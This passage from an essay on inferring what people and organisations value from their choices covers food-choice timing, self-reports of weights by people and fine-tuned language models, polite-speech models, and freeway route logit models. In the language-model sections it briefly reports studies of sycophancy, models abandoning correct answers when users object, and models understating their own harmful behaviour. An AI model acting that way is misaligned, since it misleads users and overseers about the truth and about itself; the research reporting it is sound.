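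Including separate starting times makes little difference to how well a model predicts choices. When Maier and colleagues predicted choices they had not used to fit the models, the average squared error was 0.163 with separate starting times and 0.170 without. Thirty-seven people also made food choices on two occasions two weeks apart, and 92% of them weighted the same attribute more heavily both times. So an ordinary weight is a useful guide to what someone will choose in similar conditions, but a much poorer guide to why.

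### Comparing attributes, comparing options and looking

Even the time-varying model assumes that people compare foods one attribute at a time. They might instead work out each option's overall value and compare the totals. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek tested both ideas in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, in which 35 people chose between offers such as 3 euros today and 5 euros in 90 days.

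Suppose two people can each take 3 euros today or 5 euros in 90 days. One compares attributes, weighing 2 extra euros against 90 extra days. The other compares options, shrinking each amount according to its delay, for example by dividing it by 1 + 0.01 × days. The 5 euros are then worth 2.63, so this person takes the 3 euros today. If both payments are moved 90 days later, the person who compares attributes has no reason to change, because the differences are still 2 euros and 90 days. For the person who compares options, the 3 euros are now worth 1.58 and the 5 euros 1.79, so this person chooses the 5 euros. The two could therefore make the same choice about today's offer, and look equally impatient, while deciding in different ways.

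A formula that compares options attribute by attribute predicted 80% of the choices about waiting that the researchers had held back for testing, against 76% for a formula that compares whole options. The two predicted choices about sharing money equally well. Participants differed in which method best described their choices, and activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, followed each person's best-fitting method. A drug that blocks dopamine weakened people's reliance on their usual method. These results suggest that the two formulas describe a real difference in how people decide.

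Where people look also matters, since they tend to choose the option they look at longer. In two eye-tracking experiments, Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, found that participants favoured the lottery they looked at longer, and the one they looked at last, to the same extent for losses as for gains. A common explanation for the effect of gaze is that the option people are not looking at counts for only part of its value, but this predicts the opposite preference for losses. If two lotteries are each worth −$10 and the unwatched one counts for half, it seems to be worth −$5, so people should prefer it.

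Eum and colleagues conclude that people judge each lottery by where it falls between the worst and best on offer, so that even a loss counts as slightly positive. Scaled weights also depend on ranges, but here the range seems to affect the decision itself. The experiments were about attention to whole options rather than to attributes such as health. Researchers still disagree about how much looking at an option leads people to choose it, and how much people simply look at what they already prefer.

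### Hoffman's warning

Psychologists knew long before these models that a formula can predict decisions without describing how people make them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discussed clinicians who diagnose patients from test scores and other information. A weighted sum of the scores may reproduce a clinician's diagnoses even if the clinician never adds anything up. The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

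Weighted sums worked very well. For one diagnostic task, *Man vs Model of Man* reports that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements were generally more accurate than the clinicians. A formula that is more accurate than the person it imitates can't describe that person perfectly. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed a well-known set of diagnoses and found that weighted sums fitted the clinicians less well than formulas that also took account of how scattered a patient's scores were.

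Rules of thumb can produce apparent weights in the same way. For example, a strict shopper might buy a snack only if it is both tasty and healthy, while an easy-going shopper might buy any snack that is either.

| Snack | Tasty | Healthy | Strict shopper | Easy-going shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Yes | Yes | Buys | Buys |
| Doughnut | Yes | No | Refuses | Buys |
| Raw kale | No | Yes | Refuses | Buys |
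| Stale crisps | No | No | Refuses | Refuses |

An analyst scores each "yes" as 1, each "no" as 0 and each purchase as 1, then finds the weighted sum that comes closest to the purchases:

Strict shopper: −0.25 + 0.5 × tasty + 0.5 × healthy

Easy-going shopper: 0.25 + 0.5 × tasty + 0.5 × healthy

If the analyst predicts a purchase whenever the sum is above 0.5, both formulas correctly predict the choices for all four snacks. They also give both shoppers the same equal weights, although neither shopper trades taste for health. The weights suggest that enough taste would make up for poor health. For the strict shopper no amount would, which the analyst could discover by offering her more and more delicious doughnuts. Once she has seen that the doughnut is unhealthy, she needn't think about its taste.

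Response times can also help rule out some processes. Maier and colleagues considered whether the fastest choices in their data might be guesses or habits. Choices that people made before they started weighing the later attribute were at least as sensitive to the earlier attribute as slower choices were, whereas guesses would be less sensitive. Hoffman's warning still applies to their model, because nobody observes a starting time directly. The model's estimates of when people started weighing health agreed only moderately with those from the mouse movements, with a correlation of 0.50 among the 18 students who had both.

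### Whether a low weight means caring little

Health has no weight in Ben's half-second choices, although it has twice the strength for him that it has for Ana. Sullivan and Huettel conclude more generally that people who consider health late can make unhealthy choices against their own preferences. The cue experiments fit this, because a five-second message on a screen probably reminded people that they cared about their health rather than making them start to care. Some may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, especially in Tusche and Hutcherson's study, where participants were told to focus on health while choosing.

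A more serious difficulty is that health may come to mind late because a person cares little about it. The healthy eaters considered health earlier than the other groups did, as one would expect if concern affects timing. Maier and colleagues found no sign that the delay came from slowness in judging how healthy a food is, since people who took longer to rate foods for health did not consider health later when choosing. So timing can obscure how much someone cares about health, but it may also partly reflect it.

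Extra time would help to tell these apart. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that a waiting period before a choice might increase the influence of health. If someone's weight on health rises sharply with more time, as Ben's does, it was low because health entered the decision late. If it stays low, health probably has little strength for that person.

Timing, like strength, can reflect what a person values, though. Maier and colleagues suggest that a dieter who can't persuade herself that ice cream tastes bad might do better to think about health first and rule out the worst options before she considers taste. They don't know whether people can do this deliberately. If people can, thinking about health early would be one way the dieter acts on her values.

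### The functionalist reply

Someone who thinks valuing consists in effects on choices has a good answer to the example of Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben have the same weight only in one-second decisions. With half a second they choose differently, and with two seconds they would choose differently again if the difference in taste were big enough. Time pressure is one more condition under which an observer can compare choices, like a longer detour for the walker. The strict and easy-going shoppers also differ in what they buy, even though their weights are the same. None of these examples involves two people who would make the same choices in every condition but value different things.

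Two numbers, Ben's strength and starting time, are enough to predict what he will do with any amount of time, so this reply is not empty in the way it would be if it gave each situation its own weight.

But as with the road safety official, no single weight then measures how much Ben values health. The reply also doesn't settle which differences in choice reflect differences in what someone values. Suppose Ben considers health late only because the label is in small print. His hurried choices would be the same as before, but nobody would say that he cares less about health than someone with better eyesight. A functionalist can correctly answer that larger print would change his choices. But to explain why those choices are a better guide to what he values, the functionalist has to say something about what the small print was preventing, and that requires more than listing what he would choose.

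If weights are only evidence of what someone values, the experiments make a low weight harder to interpret than a high one. If health strongly affects what Ben takes, health or something that goes with it must have entered his decision in time to matter. If health has almost no effect, he may not care about it, or he may have reached for the cake before he thought about health.

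## People and language models describing their own weights

Someone who wants to know whether Ben cares little about health or only thinks of it late could ask him. Suppose he says health matters to him as much as taste, but his hurried choices give it no weight. He may be wrong about himself, or his choices may be a poor guide to what he values. He and the analyst may also mean different things by "health". For more than 50 years, psychologists have compared people's accounts of their own weights with their choices. Researchers now do the same with language models.

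### Judges and their cues

In the early studies, a psychologist asked someone to judge many cases, such as students described by several test scores. The psychologist fitted a weighted sum to the judgements and then asked the judge how much each score had counted. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found that the stated and fitted weights agreed only partly. Judges tended to overstate their use of minor information and understate their reliance on one or two major items. For example, a judge with fitted weights of 75, 20 and 5 might report 45, 30 and 25.

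In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly explain their choices with general theories about what ought to have mattered. Later experiments on "choice blindness" seem to support them. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes hands them the other one and asks why they chose it. Many explain what makes the face they were handed more attractive. So people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, though that doesn't show that they are usually wrong about why they made the choices they did make.

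Stated and fitted weights can match poorly even when people have insight into their own choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out that the judge may be inconsistent, or that the analyst may have measured something other than what the judge was describing. The analyst may also have fitted the wrong formula. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) criticize studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up all the attributes. They fitted several formulas to each person's choices and found that the full weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of people. The others seemed to use shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute.

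### Choosing homes and films

Morris and his co-authors asked people in the United States to make 100 choices, each between two options with nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, which differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute.

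For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately. Excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

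These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher number.

People might describe their weights accurately by remembering their choices and working out what they must have cared about. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for estimating the weights accurately. The strangers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own, even though the choosers were not paid for accuracy. So the choosers knew something about their weights that was not obvious from the record of their choices. This is some evidence against the view that a weight only summarises choices, because it suggests that the choices and the report have a common source in the person.

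People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. This limits how much people's reports can help when several formulas fit the same choices. The experimenters also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do when looking for a flat.

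### Macbeth buys a condo

Nobody knows a person's true weights, so Morris and his co-authors had to compare people's reports with estimates of their weights. With a language model, researchers can set the weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. For each agent, a computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the five attributes in its decision. The researchers rescaled the attribute levels so that attributes in different units were comparable. Each agent scored its options with an additive model and always chose the one with the higher score.

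Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −90 for ceiling height. Two condos are identical except that one has more floor area, by half the range of floor areas, and higher ceilings, by half the range of ceiling heights. The extra space adds 30 points and the higher ceilings subtract 45, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo.

The researchers fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each agent, without ever stating the weights. The models then made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them. The correlation between the estimated weights and those the computer had drawn was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the agents' preferences.

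Next, the researchers asked each model to imagine being Macbeth and choosing between two condos, but to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights in the models' own choices at 0.54 and 0.50, so they accounted for 25% to 30% of the variation in those weights.

The models couldn't have got accurate descriptions of their weights from common sense, because the weights were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. Without the extra training, the original models' answers to the same questions were almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models also couldn't look back at their earlier choices, because each question came in a separate conversation.

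The researchers then gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had never seen these agents' choices, so they used whatever preferences they already associated with each character. Training on reports about the original agents also improved reports about the new ones.

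| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights in new choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in choices and the original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in choices and reports, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in choices and reports, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for new agents, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
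| The same for new agents, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the correlations after training are close to the best results for people, about 0.80. The comparison is rough, because the human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the model figures are calculated from 500 weights pooled across 100 agents.

The results for the new agents are also harder to interpret. Jean Valjean's weights were not drawn at random, so a model could choose a cereal by common sense and use the same common sense to guess its weights. Macbeth's random weights rule out this explanation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report a possible sign of such guessing in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked 12 language models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its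 predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. Its predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28. The models seemed to know how AI systems tend to behave but little about themselves in particular.

### Whether the model looks up a fact

People and language models can also report accurately on themselves because they have learned a fact about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that, without examining its own structure, correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that description. A man whose wife has often told him that he always takes the window seat can report this accurately without noticing how he chooses seats.

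In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel consider the Macbeth experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they object that training on Macbeth's choices may have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which the model then retrieves when asked. Plunkett and his co-authors had already said that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own processing, which accuracy alone can't establish. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the model.

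*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) repeated the experiment with models from the Qwen3 family, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. A model's choices and its reports should depend on the same parts of the network if the reports come from whatever drives the choices, and on different parts if the model answers questions from a separate stored fact.

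The researchers trained the models only on choices. The largest model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights in its choices correlated with Macbeth-style targets at 0.82, but its reports correlated with those weights at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned the choices almost as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Two of them gave reports that tended to be the reverse of their actual weights, which the researchers can't explain.

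A language model processes text through a series of layers. As the largest model's reports improved, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that the mechanisms that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

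For the main test, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair learned the same new character from the same data, and both chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the patterns match and 0 means they are unrelated, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.36.

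The team then switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and checked how well the model did the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than those that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of their behaviour.

This is good evidence that at least many of the accurate models don't report their weights from a completely separate stored fact. But it is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers built every accurate reporter on the 3,000-step model and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step model, and longer training might itself make the two tasks share more components. The two groups' scores also overlap, and the researchers suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from what drives its choices.

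The result doesn't meet the stronger demand of Singh and his co-authors either. A model could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" once and use it both to choose and to report, without representing its own decision-making. But this matters less for whether reports are good evidence of weights. If the model turns down high ceilings because of the stored fact, a report that retrieves that fact correctly identifies what drives the choice.

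### What people say they want from AI answers

People's stated priorities can also differ from their choices because the analyst measured the wrong attributes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,396 people who had rated how important it was for an AI system's answers to be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. The participants then held conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100.

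The survey had not asked about length, but length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer, a typical difference in length, scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

The researchers measured each attribute with a simple count or score from the text. For "factual and informative" answers, they counted numbers and capitalised words. People who said an attribute was especially important to them did not reward answers that scored high on its measure noticeably more than other people did, though this does not necessarily mean that people don't know what they want.

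When the researchers replaced these measures with other participants' opinions of the models that had written the answers, people who gave priority to an attribute did favour models that others considered strong on it. Counting capital letters was evidently a poor way to measure how informative an answer was. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, so someone who rewards length may be rewarding what she takes to be information. Similarly, the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the frog's legs was responding to a sign of a good kitchen.

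The better match has its own weakness. Models that people considered strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others too, and the opinions described each model in general, not the answer in front of the participant. When Chen and colleagues removed this overall impression of quality, the match became weaker but did not disappear.

More specific statements predicted specific weights better. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, while their priorities among the seven surveyed attributes did not predict how much weight they gave it. Asking someone how important salary is differs in a similar way from asking what she would give up for an extra $3,000 a month. A person can be right that she cares about informative answers and still be unable to say how many extra words she will accept to get them.

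### Inferring aims from polite remarks

Reports are themselves a kind of choice, because a speaker decides what to say and may care about more than accuracy. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, study this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A friend has baked a cake, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The speaker chooses among eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The value of each remark is:

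U = w1 × informing + w2 × being kind + w3 × making the right impression

A remark is informative to the extent that it helps the listener work out the true number of stars, measured by the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to that number. It is kind to the extent that the listener infers a high number. It makes the right impression if the listener infers the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose remarks with a higher U, but doesn't always choose the best one.

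This simplified example uses invented numbers for a one-star cake and leaves out impressions. The last three columns give U for different weights on informing and kindness.

| Remark | Informing | Kindness | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.22 | 1.2 | **0.21** | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.20 | 2.4 | −0.12 | **0.60** | 1.32 |
| "Good" | −3.00 | 3.9 | −0.93 | 0.45 | **1.83** |

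When a cake is bad, a speaker who mostly wants to inform says "terrible", one who mostly wants to be kind says "good", and one who gives the aims equal weight says "not amazing". An observer can infer a speaker's weights from many such remarks. In the original study, people trying to be both informative and kind did favour indirect remarks like "not amazing" for bad cakes.

Murthy and colleagues gave the same task to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they told the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the fitted weights moved in the expected directions, and by more than they did in people given similar instructions. Models told to make the listener feel good put less weight on informing and more on making the right impression, which was one of kindness. The researchers suggest this is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the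 truth.

The researchers also followed smaller models through training on human or artificial feedback. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the type of feedback.

These weights depend on which aims the formula includes. A language model might choose "not amazing" because that phrase is common in reviews, and the analysis would still express its choices as a balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and her co-authors accept that the aims in a theory of human politeness may not best describe language models.

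The work also suggests a reason to be careful with self-reports, since a speaker that can shade the truth about a cake can do the same about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. A mismatch like this may show more about what a model's answers tend to favour, such as sounding harmless, than about what the model can detect about its own choices.

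### Whether valuing requires being able to say so

Some philosophers think that valuing something involves believing it is worthwhile, and people can usually report such a belief. But requiring an accurate report would be too strict. The walker may not notice that quiet draws her to the river until a friend points it out, but she valued quiet before then. Rafael suffers when Germany loses at football, yet he denies that football is worth anything. Agents without language can't report anything, though *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that some animals may still be able to introspect.

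A functionalist can treat a report as one more effect of the state of valuing, alongside choices and emotions. This fits the theory of persons that Lewis had in mind, since it is common sense that people who want something will often say so if asked. But it goes beyond the claim that valuing consists in having weights, because those weights come from choices alone. In each of the 32 pairs of models, both members chose by nearly the same weights, so a functionalist who considers only choices has to treat them alike, while one who also considers reports can distinguish them.

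Reports are also useful to someone who thinks weights are only evidence of valuing, as long as the reports add information beyond the choices. If a man infers that he likes window seats from having always sat in them, his report adds nothing to the record of where he sat. Morris's participants described their own weights better than strangers who had seen the same choices, so their reports did add information.

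When a person's report of what he values conflicts with the weights inferred from his choices, what he does after learning about the mismatch is better evidence of what he values than either the report or the weights alone. Suppose Ben has said that health matters to him, and an analyst shows him that his choices give it almost no weight. He might shrug and admit that he cares less than he thought, in which case his report was a mistake. Or he might be annoyed with himself and start reading labels before he reaches for the cake, in which case his report expressed a concern that his choices had failed to reflect.

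Even when an agent's choices and reports agree, they may not be enough to show what it values. After its training, GPT-4o counts high ceilings against a condo when choosing for Macbeth, and it can say with fair accuracy how much weight it gives them. Few people would conclude that it cares about ceilings. An actor who had studied Macbeth's tastes could make the same choices and give the same report without sharing those tastes. We would learn that he doesn't share them from how he chooses, talks and feels when looking for a home of his own.

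## Freeway routes: the weights of a government department

A government department chooses between options that differ in several attributes, and an economist can estimate weights from its decisions much as from a shopper's. But the department has no private life to compare with its official choices, unlike the actor who plays Macbeth, whose own tastes we could learn about by watching him look for a home.

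The economist Daniel McFadden studied how the California Division of Highways chose routes for the state's freeways. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975), he developed a method for inferring, from an organisation's decisions, a rule that it behaves as if it were following. In a second article under the same title (1976), he applied the method to the Division's routes. He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the Division used, how much weight it implicitly gave to indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes.

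The words "as if" matter here. The rule need not appear in any manual, and no official needs to have had it in mind.

### The logit model

No formula will match every route a department chooses, because every formula leaves something out. The engineers may have known about an unstable hillside that the analyst never heard of. McFadden's logit model therefore predicts chances. Each route gets a score V, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and a route's chance rises with its score:

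chance of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Here e is about 2.718. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Two routes with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The higher-scoring route has a 73% chance if it leads by 1 and a 98% chance if it leads by 4.

Suppose an analyst studies an invented department and estimates this score:

V = −0.2 × cost in millions of dollars − 0.01 × homes demolished

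A valley route would cost $60 million and demolish 100 homes, so it scores −12 − 1 = −13. A hill route would cost $64 million and demolish 20 homes, so it scores −12.8 − 0.2, which is also −13. The department is equally likely to choose either, as if saving 80 homes were worth $4 million, or $50,000 a home. Dividing the coefficients gives the same answer, since 0.01 ÷ 0.2 is 0.05 million dollars. If the hill route cost $69 million instead, its score would fall to −14, and the department would choose the valley 73% of the time.

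*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes two ways to interpret a probability like that 73%, both of which use the same formula. Psychologists who built earlier models of this kind treated choice itself as partly random, so the department might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. McFadden assumes that each chooser always takes the option it likes best, and that the uncertainty comes from what the analyst doesn't know. On his view, 73% of decisions that look alike on cost and homes have other features that lead the department to prefer the valley.

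The basic model implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, which McFadden himself pointed out as a weakness. Suppose the valley and hill routes each have a 50% chance, and an engineer proposes a second hill route one street away from the first, with the same cost and the same number of homes. The model now gives each route a one-third chance, so the valley's chance drops even though the new route is almost identical to the first hill route. One would expect the two hill routes to share the hill's original 50%. McFadden's later models allow for this by grouping similar options.

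### Why only ratios can be compared

Suppose the analyst also studies departments in two other states. The last column gives each department's chance of choosing the valley route at $60 million over the hill route at $69 million.

| Department | Coefficient on $1 million | Coefficient on one home | Implied value of a home | Chance of the valley route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | −0.01 | $50,000 | 73% |
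| Second | −0.1 | −0.005 | $50,000 | 62% |
| Third | −0.1 | −0.01 | $100,000 | 52% |

The second department's coefficients on homes and money are both half the first's, so it would pay the same $50,000 to save a home. It cares about homes as much as the first does, but its choices are less predictable. The third department has the same coefficient on homes as the first but would pay twice as much to save one.

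The model can't measure a weight separately from the effect of influences that the analyst hasn't recorded. Each coefficient it produces is the underlying weight multiplied by a scale factor, which, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, is inversely proportional to the spread of those influences. If they vary twice as much in one state as in another, and the underlying weights are the same, all of the first state's coefficients come out half as large. Researchers call this the scale problem. Dividing one coefficient by another from the same state cancels the factor.

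It affects individuals too. The formula for the hungry students' snack choices was a logit model, so a student with lower weights than a classmate on both taste and health may simply have chosen less consistently. Finding out which of them cares more about health relative to taste requires comparing each student's ratio of health weight to taste weight.

### Indirect costs and politics

A logit model turns each of McFadden's questions about the Division into a question about which terms belong in the score and how large their coefficients are. One question is how the Division compares benefits with costs. For example, one route might bring benefits of $30 million at a cost of $10 million, and another $70 million at a cost of $40 million. A department that subtracts costs from benefits prefers the second route, because its net benefit is $30 million rather than $20 million. A department that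 divides benefits by costs prefers the first, which returns $3 for every dollar rather than $1.75. Enough choices like this would show which calculation better fits the department's decisions.

Indirect costs can include losses outside the construction budget, such as those of residents who have to move. If the coefficient is −0.2 for each million dollars that the department spends and −0.05 for each million dollars that residents lose, the department acts as if a dollar lost by residents mattered as much as 25 cents of its own spending.

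The analyst could test for political influence by adding a term that equals 1 if the city council opposes a route and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient of −1 would mean that the department acts as if avoiding the council's opposition were worth $5 million. But the department might not care about the council. Councils tend to oppose harmful routes, so if the analyst hasn't measured all the harm, opposition may be a proxy for the rest, as frog's legs were for a good kitchen.

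A more recent study of another Californian project, the high-speed railway that voters approved in a 2008 referendum, did find political influence. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) modelled how much each area would gain economically and found that people were more likely to support the railway if their own area stood to gain more. They then compared the planned network with alternative designs and inferred that the planners had strong preferences for political support.

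The inference holds only if the planners could have chosen the alternative designs and had some idea of how voters would respond. Planners who thought support would be the same wherever the stations went could not have placed them to win votes.

### Three members and three routes

So far we have treated the department as a single chooser, but several people usually have a say in a public decision, and together they can choose in a way that none of them would alone. Suppose a committee of three compares routes two at a time. One member votes only on cost, another only on homes and the third only on travel time, and the committee chooses whichever route gets at least two votes. The table ranks three routes on each attribute, with 1 the best.

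| Route | Cost | Homes | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

- A beats B, because it is better on cost and homes.
- B beats C, because it is better on cost and travel time.
- C beats A, because it is better on homes and travel time.

The committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although every member has a consistent ranking. No additive model can fit these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. The order of voting decides which route gets built. If the committee first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, it builds C, but if it starts with B and C, it builds A.

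The committee can also appear to have weights that no member has. A logit model fitted to its choices over many pairs of routes would give cost, homes and travel time each a coefficient, because all three affect the result. The ratio for homes and cost might well be $50,000 a home. But the member who votes on cost wouldn't pay a dollar to save a home, and the member who votes on homes would pay any amount. The committee doesn't have this rate of substitution either. A route that is one dollar cheaper and saves one more home gets two votes, even if it adds half an hour to every journey.

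Majority voting doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the routes differ only in cost and homes, and the three members would pay up to $20,000, $50,000 and $90,000 to save a home. A majority votes to save homes whenever doing so costs less than $50,000 per home, so the committee chooses exactly as its middle member would.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes a single car buyer who compares cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and picks whichever is better on more of the three. The buyer's choices can form the same circle as the votes of a university hiring committee. But the buyer is using a shortcut to save mental effort, while the committee is following the university's voting rules, so Guala points out that they would need different remedies. Presenting the options differently might help the buyer, but the university would have to change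 its rules to break the committee's circle.

### Whether choices are enough

If a committee's preferences can come from a voting rule, it is unclear what an economist means by saying that a department prefers one route to another. In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices do not differ in any further way.

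The freeway case shows why it is attractive to define weights by choices alone. One department might pay $50,000 to save a home because its manual requires it, another because it fears lawsuits, and a third because its officials feel sorry for the residents. An economist predicting which routes they will choose if construction costs rise can use the same figure for all three, without deciding whether a department has a mind.

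Dietrich and List reply that sciences don't fix their evidence in advance. Physicists' theories included the Higgs boson long before any experiment detected it. Economists could likewise read the department's manual and the minutes of its meetings, or interview its officials. Their comparison with archaeology also implies that a theory could be about something other than choices even if choices were the only evidence.

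The extra evidence can help economists make predictions. If the state stops homeowners from suing, the department that feared lawsuits will have less reason to spare homes, while the other two will have as much reason as before. An economist who knows their reasons can predict this. Gul and Pesendorfer could correctly answer that the departments still differ in their choices, because they would choose differently under the new law. But the departments' past choices don't show this difference, so an economist who accepts no other evidence would have to wait for them to choose under the new law.

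### Choices and beliefs

A more serious problem for behaviourists is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example of Guala's, Tony and Vincent have opposite preferences but both go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight.

The same problem arises when we infer how much the department values a home. If it chooses the valley route at $60 million over the hill route at $69 million, it seems to value each of the 80 extra homes at no more than $112,500. But suppose its engineers were using an old map and thought the valley route would demolish only 20 homes, the same number as the hill route. They would then have chosen the valley route because it was cheaper, and their choice would show nothing about how much the department values homes.

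McFadden found that beliefs matter for travellers too. He notes in an *Access Magazine* article that people respond more to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the loss in value of their cars. Many drivers may not notice how large this loss is, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that they give it little weight.

A behaviourist who tried to infer the beliefs from choices as well would first need to know the preferences. If Tony walks past Vesuvio, we can conclude that he thinks it is closed only if we already know that he would rather eat there. Guala calls this a circle with no satisfactory way out.

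The theorems about gambles that Meacham and Weisberg criticise derive probabilities and utilities together from choices, but they usually assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever else happens. Suppose a department is indifferent between getting an extra $1 million if next winter is wet and getting it if next winter is dry. It may think the two are equally likely and the money would be equally useful in either, or it may think a wet winter has only a 25% chance but the money would be three times as useful then, because roads flood. Since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1, both explanations fit the department's indifference. Asking the engineers for their forecast would help, but a strict behaviourist can't use their answer as evidence of a belief.

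Many economists hold the milder view that choices are evidence of preferences but are distinct from them. Dietrich and List point out that this view is compatible with preferences being mental states, even if choices are the only evidence economists use. The objection about beliefs doesn't refute this view, but the view leaves open what the choices are evidence of.

### Preferences as mental states

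Dietrich and List's main argument for mentalism compares economics with physics. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories need them, although nobody sees an electron directly. The best economic theories likewise need preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept that these are real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Since they have the roles of mental states, it is reasonable to count them as such.

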